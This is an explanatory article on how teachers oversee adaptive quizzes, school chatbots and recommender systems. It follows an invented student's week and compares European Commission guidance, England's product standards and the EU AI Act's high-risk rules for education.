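# How teachers oversee AI in adaptive quizzes, chatbots and recommender systems: what the guidance requires and what the evidence shows

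## The three tools, and what it means for a teacher to oversee them

Some of the artificial intelligence (AI) software that schools use deals directly with students. An adaptive quiz chooses the next question based on the student's earlier answers. A chatbot answers questions in conversation. A recommender system ranks activities, materials or courses and suggests some of them for a particular student. Teachers remain responsible for their students' learning when these tools are in use. Their role is usually called human oversight, which means a person's ability, in practice, to understand, check, change, overrule or stop what an AI system does.

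Adaptive platforms are older than AI chatbots, and their developers decided while building them whether a technique suited a particular teaching purpose. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026), that job is now shifting to teachers, because general-purpose chatbots are entering classrooms though they weren't designed for teaching.

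In the 2025 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries reported using an AI chatbot at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results, reports that one student in five uses chatbots almost daily for schoolwork.

Surveys agree less on how many teachers use AI. Two American surveys put the share near 60%. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports Gallup's finding that 59% of school educators used it last year, and Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*, reports 61% of teachers for 2025, up from 34% in 2023. But GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports 85% for the 2024–25 school year, from a Center for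 Democracy & Technology survey. Presumably the surveys counted different things as use or reached different teachers. None of these headline figures separates adaptive quizzes or recommenders from other AI tools, so they don't show how common those two are.

When teachers use AI matters more for oversight than how much they use it. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports that half of the teachers who answered the UK survey service Teacher Tapp use AI to create quizzes, and only 11% use it to deliver live lessons. A teacher who drafts a quiz with AI in advance reads it before any student does, but students usually see what an adaptive quiz or chatbot produces before the teacher does.

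### One student's week

Tilda, an invented student, is fourteen and learning to solve linear equations with her maths teacher, Mr Brandt. On Monday evening she opens an adaptive quiz on her phone. The software uses her answers, and perhaps how long she took over each, to choose the next question and update a mastery estimate on Mr Brandt's screen. This estimate is the software's running probability that a student has learned a skill. Tilda can solve these equations, but she keeps missing the minus key on the small keypad and gets three of her first five answers wrong. The software lowers its estimate and gives her easier questions.

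Tilda sees each new question a second after she answers the last one, but Mr Brandt doesn't see the results until Tuesday, if he looks at them. A badly chosen question wastes less than a minute of Tilda's time, which hardly matters. The low estimate of her ability matters more, because it stays in the system after the quiz ends.

Monday's quiz is formative assessment: its purpose is to guide further learning, and it has no effect on a final grade. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a qualification or progression to the next stage. Nothing in the software settles which of the two a quiz is. If Mr Brandt copies Monday's percentages into his gradebook, he has turned a formative quiz into a summative one, and a poor one at that, since an adaptive quiz gives different students different questions. Eighty per cent on easy equations and sixty per cent on hard ones do not belong on the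 same scale. (EU law has its own test for which educational systems are high-risk and so carry extra duties, and that test does not simply follow the line between graded and ungraded work.)

On Wednesday night, Tilda asks the school's chatbot when her science report is due. This is an FAQ chatbot, which gives information about dates, rules and courses, rather than a tutoring chatbot, which helps with the subject itself. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up matching passages in the school's documents before writing a reply. It replies "Friday". Her science teacher had moved the deadline to Thursday and announced the change in a lesson Tilda missed, but nobody had updated the course handbook.

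The European Commission describes retrieval as a way to reduce hallucination, meaning fluent answers with no basis in fact. In this case, the program retrieves the right page and reports it accurately, but the page is out of date. Only Tilda sees the answer, and she has no reason to doubt it, so she hands in her report a day late. One wrong output is enough to cause harm here, whereas it took several in the quiz. The harm is easy to repair, though, because the science teacher can accept the report once she hears what happened.

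A tutoring chatbot's mistakes are harder to undo. A student who asks for an explanation does not yet understand the material, so she is a bad judge of the answer. If the chatbot teaches her a wrong rule about minus signs, she may use it for weeks before anyone notices.

On Friday the recommender produces a ranked list from Monday's mastery estimate, the units Tilda has finished and perhaps the records of students with similar histories. The top item is "Equations: first steps", an easier unit than the one her class is doing. Depending on the product and its settings, the proposal may go to Mr Brandt first for a decision, or it may appear directly on Tilda's screen when she next logs in.

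Suppose the recommendation appears on Tilda's screen and she follows it. She then spends two weeks on equations she can already solve while the class moves on to simultaneous equations. Her excellent marks in the easy unit look, on a dashboard, like proof that the recommendation was right. But it was based on earlier results that reflected her use of a phone keypad rather than her skill with equations. The Commission warns in its entry on adaptive learning that students may miss more challenging work if past performance is the only basis for setting their level.

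### Approving, watching, reviewing

Mr Brandt could have approved each output before it reached the student, watched while the student worked and stepped in, or reviewed what the software did afterwards and corrected any mistakes. The Commission combines approving and watching in a single question for teachers, about whether they can adjust a tool's proposals before a student uses them and intervene during use. The two make very different demands on a teacher's day. In Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword*, David Ross distinguishes a person who makes the final decision before anything happens from one who monitors a running system and intervenes if necessary.

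A teacher cannot realistically approve each question an adaptive quiz selects before the student sees it, because the software selects them too quickly. If 28 students each answer a question every 40 seconds, the software makes 42 choices a minute, or 840 in a twenty-minute session. At ten seconds per choice, Mr Brandt would need two hours and twenty minutes to approve them all, and students would have to wait for their next question.

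A teacher can approve an adaptive quiz's pool of questions, its range of difficulty and the level at which each student starts, but not each question as the quiz selects it. Similarly, when a chatbot composes its replies, someone can check the handbook in advance but not the replies. If a chatbot only returns fixed answers, someone can read them all beforehand, and that may well be the better design for deadlines and rules. Recommendations come slowly enough for a teacher to approve each one. For a class of 28, one recommendation per student per week takes about half an hour to review at a minute each.

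| Tool | Approve beforehand | Watch and step in | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive quiz | Question pool and settings only | In class, with a live dashboard | Read the answers behind a surprising estimate and correct it |
| FAQ chatbot | Source documents, or every answer if the answers are fixed | Seldom, since students ask at any hour | Read the log, correct the source, tell the students who asked |
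| Tutoring chatbot | Its instructions and the materials it draws on | In a supervised lesson | Read a sample of conversations |
| Recommender system | Each proposal, if the product holds it for the teacher | Move a student who has started the wrong unit | Check each month which students the software sent to easier work |

The same tool can belong in a different column depending on whether a student uses it in class or at home. Had Tilda taken Monday's quiz in class, Mr Brandt might have noticed three wrong answers from a student who usually gets these right, walked over and seen the keypad. Because she took it at home, he could only review it afterwards.

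Reviewing comes too late for the first student, but it can still help the rest. If a teacher sees in the chatbot's log that eleven students asked about the science report, she can write to all eleven and have the handbook corrected before more students ask. She can do this only if the school has a log it can read. When Tilda asks a general-purpose chatbot her question on her own account, the school has no record of it, and her teachers can't approve, watch or review the exchange. The OECD's 46% figure does not distinguish chatbots that schools supply from those that students find themselves.

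When teachers have to choose which tool to check, the size and speed of the harm seem a better guide than how sophisticated the software is. A wrong quiz question wastes seconds, and the next answer may correct it, but a wrongly recommended unit wastes two weeks while the student still gets good marks. If Mr Brandt has only half an hour a week for checking, he should probably spend it on the recommendations.

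### When the teacher is present and the checking is not

A product can enforce approval. Ross describes Co-Grader, a grading tool that will not export grades to Google Classroom until the teacher clicks an approval button. Gabriel Adamante, one of its founders, told Ross that by clicking, teachers declare that they have gone through the feedback. The lock guarantees that a person acted before the grades went out, but not that the person read anything, because the click looks the same however long the teacher spent reading.

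Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Suppose the recommender does hold its proposals for Mr Brandt's approval, and he opens the list late on Friday afternoon. He watched Tilda solve two equations at the board on Wednesday, so if he thought about her for ten seconds, he would realise that the easier unit makes no sense. But she is nineteenth on the list, the first eighteen proposals looked fine, and he clicks "accept". The same bias may lead him to skip a student entirely if the dashboard shows no warning beside the student's name. The belief that AI is neutral and objective adds to this bias, and the Commission warns that it can lead to overconfidence in what a tool proposes.

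If he had stopped at Tilda's name and kept her in the class's unit, that would have been an override, a teacher's decision to replace or set aside the system's output. Overrides can also be wrong, as when a teacher who distrusts software in general rejects the easier unit for a student who really is lost and needs it. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well a teacher oversees a system, since a teacher who never overrides it may have excellent software or may have stopped reading its proposals.

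Over-reliance is a broader term than automation bias. It means using AI output where one's own checking or effort was needed, in a single decision or as a habit. Mr Brandt's click on Friday was over-reliance caused by automation bias. Students can over-rely even on correct output, as Tilda does on Sunday when she gives her ten homework equations to a tutoring chatbot and copies out the solutions. The OECD's *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023), written jointly with the teachers' union federation Education International, calls handing work to AI in this way cognitive off-loading and raises the question of whether people lose skills they no longer exercise.

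Mr Brandt would find no errors if he reviewed Sunday's conversation. He would discover that Tilda had not done the work only if he read the log to see who had done it, or asked her to solve an equation in front of him.

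## What official guidance asks teachers to do

On 5 March 2026 the European Commission launched the revised edition of its guidelines for educators, along with companion guidelines on disinformation, digital content and informatics. The date comes from *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, which took part in the expert group behind the guidelines.

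Most of the practical advice in the European Commission's guidelines consists of questions, grouped under eight headings from human oversight to accountability. Each heading has one list for the teacher and another for the school. If the answer to a question is "no", someone should do more, such as ask the supplier, consult the school's management or add a safeguard, but the tool is not necessarily ruled out. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission says they are not a guide to enforcing the EU's AI Act, which imposes its own duties.

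A teacher can honestly answer "no" to a question without losing the software. This is probably wise, because a teacher who expected to lose it over one bad answer would have a reason to write "yes". But the Commission also sets no minimum that a tool has to meet, so a school could answer "no" to every question and keep using the tool.

### The oversight questions, and what a "yes" takes

Under human agency and oversight, the European Commission first asks teachers whether they know what to review in a tool's output and how to check it before using it. This is simple for a worksheet, where everything that could be wrong is on the page, but harder for a recommendation. Mr Brandt can't tell from the words "Equations: first steps" whether the unit suits Tilda. He has to open Monday's answers, so he needs a product that shows them and must know it well enough to look there. The school should also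 say what function the tool serves, such as recommendation, assessment, prediction or content creation, because that determines what there is to check. Tilda's quiz assesses her, predicts what she can do and feeds a recommendation, and each of these can go wrong separately.

The next question on the list is whether teachers can adjust a proposal before a student uses it and intervene during use. This depends mostly on the software. The Commission asks the school whether educators can override AI-generated decisions or intervene in them. A school may well answer "yes" in good faith because its policy allows this, even if the software gives teachers no way to do it.

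Whether a teacher can detect a mistake depends on the mistake. Mr Brandt, who teaches maths, would spot a wrong rule about minus signs at once, but he would miss a wrong deadline for the science report because he never heard that it had moved. Experiments are a better guide than asking teachers, who can't remember errors they missed, so a "yes" mainly reflects their confidence. For schools, the Commission asks whether the tool has been audited for reliability in the school's own context. If an audit found one wrong date in fifty replies, the teacher still wouldn't know which reply was wrong, but the school could judge whether reading all of them was worth the time.

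The Commission then asks whether teachers can verify suggestions using their own professional judgement. They can do this only if they have formed a judgement independently of the software. Mr Brandt has formed one about Tilda because he watched her at the board. He may know only what the dashboard shows about a quiet student who does nearly all her work on the platform.

The school must also decide who reviews and validates outputs. If it names the class teacher, and reviewing one class's recommendations takes half an hour a week, a teacher with six classes would need three hours a week. In its questions to schools, the Commission does not ask whether teachers have time for this.

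Students have a part in oversight too. The Commission wants teachers to encourage them to think about why a tool made a suggestion, and to allow discussion when a suggestion makes them uncomfortable. To guide that discussion, Mr Brandt needs to know the reason himself. Under transparency, the Commission asks whether a teacher can see why one student receives an activity and another does not. Elsewhere it tells teachers that they may not need to understand how a tool works. This is consistent if a reason as plain as "she missed three of the first five questions on Monday" is enough. A product that shows only a ranked list does not provide even a simple reason like this.

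But a student who can only discuss a decision has less control than one who can refuse it. The chance to opt out appears only among the school's questions on oversight, and only "when appropriate". Tilda can tell Mr Brandt that the easier unit feels wrong, but the school decides whether she can decline it.

### Three scenarios

The European Commission applies its questions to eleven scenarios and highlights five questions for each. Three of the scenarios involve tools similar to those in Tilda's week.

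In one, a school is considering buying a learning platform that looks for early signs of learning difficulties. The platform tracks vocabulary, listening comprehension, problem-solving and memory through class activities, flags possible problems and suggests how to adapt the teaching. Four of the five highlighted questions are for the school: whether it has trained its teachers, whether the platform complies with the law, whether the school reviews the platform regularly, and whether anyone has tested it for bias, including with younger children and those with additional needs. The only question for the teacher is whether they know what to review.

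That division seems right, because the selling point of such a platform is that it flags difficulties teachers may not see. A teacher who can't see a difficulty can't confirm the flag by watching the child more closely.

A teacher needs to know how often the platform's flags are wrong, which she can learn only from the supplier or a trial. Suppose 30 of a school's 600 students have a particular difficulty, and the platform flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. It flags 24 students correctly and 57 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in three is right. A teacher who knew this would treat a flag as a reason to sit down with the student and a reading passage, and wouldn't record it as a finding. She would also monitor the unflagged students, since the platform missed six who needed help.

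The study guidance scenario allows more time for review. Students enter their interests and academic background, and the tool matches these with current course catalogues and suggests further study or training. Guidance counsellors remain responsible for going through the suggestions with each student. The highlighted questions include whether the counsellor can adjust a proposal before the student uses it and understands why the tool made it. A counsellor with half an hour and the student in the room can do both. She can't easily spot a course that the tool left out, because the other suggestions look just as sensible without it. It would help to write down two or three ideas of her own before opening the list.

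In the third scenario, a school wants to generate quizzes, worksheets and revision cards using material retrieved from a curriculum library and approved textbooks, and teachers review everything before use. The Commission's questions fit this scenario almost perfectly, because the teacher reads the material before any student does, knows the subject and can check a doubtful claim against the textbook. The weak point is time, since the school wants to cut planning time and careful review reduces the saving. If the school doesn't subtract review time when it calculates the saving, teachers will feel pressure to skim.

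### What became of the over-reliance question

The first edition, the European Commission's *Ethical guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and data* (2022), included a question under human agency and oversight about whether monitoring systems were in place to prevent overconfidence in or overreliance on the AI system. The Commission highlighted this question in a scenario very similar to Tilda's adaptive quiz, in which a primary school uses a tutoring system that adapts problems to each learner's predicted knowledge and reports progress on a dashboard.

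The 2026 edition drops the question without replacing it. The Commission still lists over-reliance among the risks of generative AI, and the teachers in a scenario about student projects worry about it. But none of the five questions highlighted for that scenario mentions it. The closest is whether students understand the model's limits and verify its output.

The closest match in the main lists is a question under societal and environmental wellbeing. The Commission asks teachers whether they have noticed AI use affecting students' motivation or mood, and gives anxiety, disinterest and dependence as examples.

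This is a loss because a school could have answered the 2022 question with evidence, such as a monthly count of the recommendations teachers accepted unread or a sample of chatbot conversations. The 2026 version relies on a teacher noticing a change in a student. It also leaves out the teacher's own habits, whereas the 2022 wording was broad enough to cover Mr Brandt clicking "accept" nineteen times on a Friday afternoon. The Commission gives no reason for the change. It may have dropped the question when it rewrote the teacher's list in the first person, since a single teacher doesn't have a monitoring system, but the question would have fitted the school's list.

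The new edition also drops two scenarios from 2022, one on the adaptive tutoring system and one on a school chatbot that guided learners and parents through enrolment, fees and technical problems. For the chatbot, the Commission asked whether the school had a strategy to monitor and test it. None of the eleven scenarios in the new edition features an adaptive quiz or an FAQ chatbot for students. Much of the space now goes to generative AI, which is understandable given how classrooms have changed since 2022, but teachers who use either of the older tools now have to adapt the questions themselves.

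In other respects the revision improves on the 2022 edition. The earlier edition asked whether the teacher's role was defined clearly enough to keep a teacher "in the loop", and a school could answer "yes" by pointing to a sentence in a policy. The revision asks teachers whether they can change a proposal before a student uses it, and it is much harder to answer "yes" to that falsely. The Commission also now separates the questions for teachers from those for schools, which the 2022 edition mixed together.

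### England starts with the supplier

In England, preventing students from over-relying on AI is primarily the supplier's responsibility. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, last updated in January 2026, mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can use them to judge a product. By default, a product for learners should ask for a first step or an explanation, offer hints, and give the final answer or full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt.

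The product should also detect when students have their thinking done for them. The Department for Education's examples are clicking to reveal a full solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an auto-completed answer, and using an option that produces the full answer. The product should report to teachers how often students ask for this kind of help and how much of it they get.

A tutoring chatbot that met these standards would have asked Tilda on Sunday to try the first of her ten equations, and Mr Brandt would have seen some record of it in a report. She could still have typed a random first step and waited for the solution, so much depends on how well a product recognises a genuine attempt. Even so, the chatbot would have provided a check while she worked, when no teacher was watching.

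Reading the reports adds to teachers' work. The Department for Education wants teachers to be told how often students request offloading, how much offloading the product delivers, how personally and emotionally engaged each student is, and how long each student used the product. If products report all four measures for each student, a teacher with a class of 28 receives 112 figures. The Department also says products should impose time limits that students can't bypass and that teachers can override only with a recorded reason. The Commission's questions don't require overrides to be recorded.

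The standards do not fully cover the three tools. They apply to generative AI, so an adaptive quiz that only selects from a fixed bank of questions seems to fall outside them. So does a general-purpose chatbot that a student finds herself, unless someone markets it or makes it available for schools. Suppliers may also be unsure what compliance looks like. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to illustrate the standards with imagined products and conversations, for a guide the university is developing with the department.

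In England, checking AI output is a main topic of the staff training module in the Department for Education's *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025), and the department's *Using AI in education* (2025) teaches school leaders how to audit their current use of AI. According to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*, the department wants teachers always to check AI's results and to use it only for "low-stakes" marking. The Commission's guidelines don't limit marking in this way. In one of their scenarios, a school pilots a tool that helps teachers score essays, and the teachers review and edit its suggestions.

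### UNESCO, the United States and Australia

UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for teachers describes what teachers should be able to do rather than what products should do. It has five areas of competence, each with three levels. In the area called human-centred mindset, the levels progress from human agency to human accountability to social responsibility. Slides by the framework's lead author, Miao (2026), list critically reviewing AI among teachers' duties. They also describe training and support as a precondition for effective AI in education, and pair upholding teachers' rights with adjusting their duties.

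Requiring training before a school uses an AI tool is stricter than the Commission's position. The Commission asks whether the school has provided training, but does not tell it to stop using the tool if it has not.

The first recommendation in the US Department of Education's 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* is to keep humans in the loop. The report compares good educational AI to an electric bicycle, whose rider steers but does less work, and contrasts it with a robot vacuum cleaner that works alone. The bicycle comparison suits a teacher drafting a quiz with AI but poorly describes an adaptive quiz on a student's phone, which the teacher doesn't steer as it runs. In July 2025 the department told recipients of federal education grants that they could spend the money on AI, including adaptive materials and tutoring, and named "educator-led" use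 as one of its principles. Neither document gives teachers a list of checks comparable to the Commission's.

Australia's education ministers agreed the *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* in 2023. Under it, teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions and remain accountable for them, and schools use tools that have been tested beforehand. Anyone in the school community who is affected by a tool can question its outputs. Like the English standards, the framework covers only generative AI.

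The Commission and the English department have the most detailed texts, and between them they divide the work roughly as follows.

| Matter | Teacher | School | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsuitable output | Review, adjust, intervene (Commission) | Name who validates outputs, audit reliability (Commission) | Test with realistic users before release (England) |
| Reasons for a recommendation | Understand them and discuss them with students (Commission) | Explain AI-supported decisions to families (Commission) | Document the decision logic (Commission) |
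| Students' over-reliance | Notice dependence (Commission), read usage reports (England) | Watch effects on wellbeing (Commission) | Give hints first, detect and report offloading (England) |
| Faults and complaints | Know whom to contact (Commission) | Set a reporting procedure (Commission) | Run a formal complaints route (England) |

The guidance differs most on students' over-reliance on AI. The Commission expects teachers to notice it, while England's education department wants the product to measure it. Measurement seems better suited to work done at home, but it covers only what students do inside the product. A teacher can check for over-reliance by asking a student to solve an equation in person, whichever chatbot the student used.

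### Checks that teachers cannot perform

One objection to this guidance is that it makes teachers responsible for checks they can't carry out. In one European Commission scenario, students receive comments on their essays from a generative model within minutes, and the Commission highlights the question of whether the teacher can review and adjust the tool's proposals before a student uses them. At four minutes an essay, reviewing the comments for a class of 28 would take nearly two hours, and students would lose the quick feedback that made the tool attractive. Under fairness, the Commission also asks teachers whether they can assess a tool's effects on different student populations, but a class may have only three students from a given group, which is too few to distinguish a pattern from chance.

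The unions' criticism is milder. ETUCE calls the guidelines a useful starting point that needs sustained support, and says teachers often face pressure to adapt without adequate support or clarity. The Independent reported that school leaders' unions in England welcomed the department's guidance on AI but said more investment was needed.

The Commission offers training, pilots and better information from suppliers. Training helps teachers decide what to review. A teacher who has learned that a mastery estimate can fall because a student typed on a phone keypad will check the answers before trusting the estimate. But training doesn't reduce the two hours spent on essay comments.

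Pilots are more promising. The Commission suggests trying a tool with one group of students first and judging it by learning outcomes, value for money and ethical use. A school could also test the teachers' oversight. Before any recommendations reach students, it could mix twenty deliberately unsuitable ones in among two hundred and count how many the teachers reject. If they reject only six, teacher approval won't reliably protect students from that tool's mistakes. The school should find this out early, because the Commission warns that schools may be unable to withdraw from some systems once they are part of school routines.

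The Commission advises schools to look for suppliers with clear technical documentation, ask about anything unclear, and agree on a contract that covers support and how the supplier will handle reported problems. England's Department for Education wants more of the checking done before a product reaches a school. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the department had assessed how incorrect information in AI learning resources and tutoring might affect children's attainment. Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, replied by pointing to the updated product standards, benchmarking and trial programmes (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026).

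The objection seems right about single outputs from fast tools, because even a well-trained teacher can't approve what a student has already read. It is weaker against the questions as a whole, because many of them concern the tool, and a school can answer those once a term. A teacher's "no" is useful information for whoever chooses the software, but that person may not work at the school. The Commission acknowledges that in some countries a central body manages purchasing and contracts. If Mr Brandt reports that he can't hold back a recommendation, his head teacher may agree with him and still have no contract to renegotiate.

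## What European law requires, and when a tool counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, is binding on schools and the companies that sell to them, unlike the European Commission's guidelines for educators. Its requirements depend mostly on whether a system is high-risk, meaning that its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. High-risk systems come with extra duties, including human oversight.

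The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the official text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. For Tilda's quiz, the software company is the provider and her school is the deployer. Mr Brandt is normally neither, because he uses the quiz on the school's behalf.

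### The education entries on the list

The list is in Annex III, where point 3 covers education and training. Its four entries, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* gives in full, cover systems intended to:

- (a) determine access or admission to educational institutions, or assign people to them
- (b) evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
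- (c) assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests

Entry (d) is about exam surveillance and hardly applies to the three tools. Entries (b) and (c) could cover almost any software that estimates what a student can do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the main aid to interpreting them and classifies dozens of examples. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

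### Sorting quizzes, chatbots and recommenders

The Commission classifies quiz software by whether the assessment is formative or summative. Software that adjusts the difficulty of material to a student's performance is not on the high-risk list, and neither are tutoring systems that give personal feedback. Software that evaluates tests, quizzes or exams counting towards a final evaluation is high-risk under entry (b). This includes intermediate grades that count towards the final one, so software that marks a weekly quiz worth 5% of the year's mark is high-risk.

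Some quizzes may not come under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A quiz that follows a rule someone wrote by hand, such as "after two wrong answers, show an easier question", probably doesn't do that. The Act bans AI that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, such as a quiz that detects boredom through a student's webcam, except for medical or safety reasons.

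The Commission's example of a chatbot that isn't high-risk is one that tells prospective students about a university's admission requirements, application process and programmes. It gives general information and doesn't influence who gets in. The chatbot that told Tilda the wrong deadline would be off the high-risk list for the same reason. She lost a day because of its mistake, but whether a system is on the list depends on its purpose, not its accuracy.

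Some recommender systems are high-risk and others are not. A platform that suggests university programmes to students based on the interests they enter is not high-risk, because students use it to make their own decisions. A tool that tests incoming students and recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes to educators is high-risk under entry (c). This applies even if the tool doesn't produce a grade, so a school can't identify high-risk software just by checking whether the results go into the gradebook.

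| Tool and intended use | High-risk in the draft? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz that adjusts difficulty during practice | No | It supports learning and decides nothing final |
| Quiz whose marks count towards a grade | Yes, entry (b) | It affects summative assessment |
| Chatbot that answers admissions questions | No | It gives general information |
| Learning assistant whose reports inform grades | Yes, entry (b) | Teachers use its output when grading |
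| Tool that suggests programmes to students | No | Students use it for their own choices |
| Tool that recommends a course level to educators | Yes, entry (c) | It affects the level a student can study |

Tilda's Friday recommendation is harder to classify than any of these. "Equations: first steps" is easier material, and software that adapts difficulty is not on the high-risk list. But under entry (c), the European Commission also includes systems that determine the most suitable level of "course, programme, or training module" for a student to follow next. If the software gives Tilda easier exercises within the unit her class is doing, it is better described as adapting difficulty. If it takes her out of that unit for two weeks, it seems closer to determining the level of module she follows next.

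### The learning assistant, step by step

In one of the Commission's examples, a tool starts outside the high-risk category and ends up inside it. Suppose Mr Brandt's school buys a personalised learning assistant. For six weeks it comments on Tilda's exercises and suggests what to practise. This use is formative, and if the product did nothing else, it would stay off the high-risk list.

At the end of the unit, the assistant generates a report with a grade, Tilda's strengths and weaknesses, and recommendations for improvement. Even the grade is feedback if only Tilda uses it, and she uses it to decide what to revise.

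In July Mr Brandt has to set her final mark and can't decide between two grades, so he uses the assistant's reports from the year's units to choose. The assistant's output has now affected a summative decision. For the Commission, that makes the assistant high-risk, even though he chose the grade himself and most of what the product does all year is formative.

Informing a decision is a low threshold. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI grade calculator that computes a weighted average of a teacher's marks can avoid being classed as high-risk, even though its result may appear on the certificate, because it performs a narrow arithmetical task and doesn't evaluate the student. The assistant, by contrast, evaluates the student's work, although it never sets the final grade.

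### When the teacher finds a use the supplier never intended

The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the provider invites teachers in the manual to consult the reports when grading, the assistant is high-risk even before Mr Brandt opens a report. If the provider sold it strictly for practice, Mr Brandt's own decision in July to consult the reports when grading doesn't by itself change the intended purpose. The Act calls a use outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider could have predicted it.

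According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a line to its terms of service. A brochure that advertises export to the school's gradebook outweighs small print that forbids grading. If a provider presents a product as suitable for everything without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose includes those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This matters for general-purpose chatbots because teachers can ask them to mark essays.

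Under Article 25, a school or other deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. These include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and few schools could do any of them.

It isn't clear how different a use must be to count as a change of purpose. Calling the school a provider seems far-fetched when Mr Brandt copies one evening's percentages into his gradebook, but less so if the maths department decides that a practice quiz will count for 20% of the year's mark. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle where the line falls between these two cases.

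A school in that position might also get no help from the supplier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, normally requires the original provider to give the new provider, here the school, documentation, details of known limitations and technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, for example by carefully labelling a quiz "practice only".

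The precaution takes little effort. Before the school year starts, the school can ask each supplier in writing whether its product is for grading or placement, and tell teachers which platforms' results may count towards a mark.

### Why adding a reviewer does not remove the label

The European Commission says a placement tool can be high-risk even if a teacher always makes the final decision. It classifies tools by their purpose, which human review doesn't change. In one of its examples, educators may accept or override a placement tool's recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because it could misclassify students and harm their chances.

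The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Letting a supplier take a system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer would be self-defeating, because the legal duty to equip and train that reviewer would no longer apply. The supplier could then provide only an "accept" button, and experiments on human review give little reason to think that is enough.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The human's role can count only as evidence that the software's task is this limited. Software that suggests interview questions to a teacher assessing a student's readiness for a course can qualify as preparation, but not if it also recommends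 a level for that student.

The exemption is also unavailable to any listed system that performs profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A mastery estimate appears to be a clear case. Profiling alone doesn't put an adaptive quiz on the list, so Tilda's practice quiz can profile her and remain off it, though data-protection law still applies.

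### Does the draft fit the words of the Act?

The European Commission limits entry (b) to evaluations that rest on summative assessment and affect a student's educational or professional path, so it concludes that an adaptive quiz falls outside the entry. Read literally, though, the entry describes such a quiz fairly well, because the software evaluates what Tilda has learned and uses the result to steer what she does next.

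If only summative assessment counts, it's hard to see what the words about steering add. They could refer to summative results that steer students, as when an end-of-year exam decides which maths set they join. But the Commission also says that evaluating learning outcomes may identify gaps in mastery and automatically steer students towards remedial modules or adaptive resources, though three paragraphs later it leaves adaptive learning systems off the list.

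The better argument for the draft is that the Act singles out education because some systems can affect the course of a person's studies and career. The Commission's public summary, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as its example. Requiring a conformity assessment for software that only picks practice questions would be odd. But software that keeps a student on easier work for a year can change what she is able to study later, even if it never awards a grade. A court could accept the Commission's conclusion for software that chooses the next question and reject it for a system like that.

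The Commission's guidelines for educators apply more widely, because their questions cover any AI tool, whatever its legal category. Their scenario includes a platform that flags possible learning difficulties. Whether that platform is high-risk depends on what the supplier intends the flags for. Under the draft, it is high-risk if the flags are meant to help decide a special-education placement. If they are meant only to help a teacher adapt lessons, the platform is closer to the draft's example of a learning companion for neurodivergent students, which is not high-risk.

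### What a school owes for a high-risk tool

Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The guidelines for educators only include a question about whether a teacher can adjust a proposal, but a provider of a high-risk recommender would break the law by offering no way to do so.

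The article explicitly requires the provider to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy that requirement, but awareness is a modest goal, since Mr Brandt could read the warning every Friday and still click "accept" at the nineteenth name.

Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the school to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Mr Brandt is competent to judge whether Tilda belongs in the advanced class, but he lacks authority if only the deputy head can change a placement. The Act doesn't specify whether support includes time, but it would be hard to call a teacher supported if they had six classes to review and no time set aside for it.

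The school also has to monitor the system and suspend it if its use seems to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell students when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. If the school controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so a placement based on a single evening's answers from a phone would be difficult to defend.

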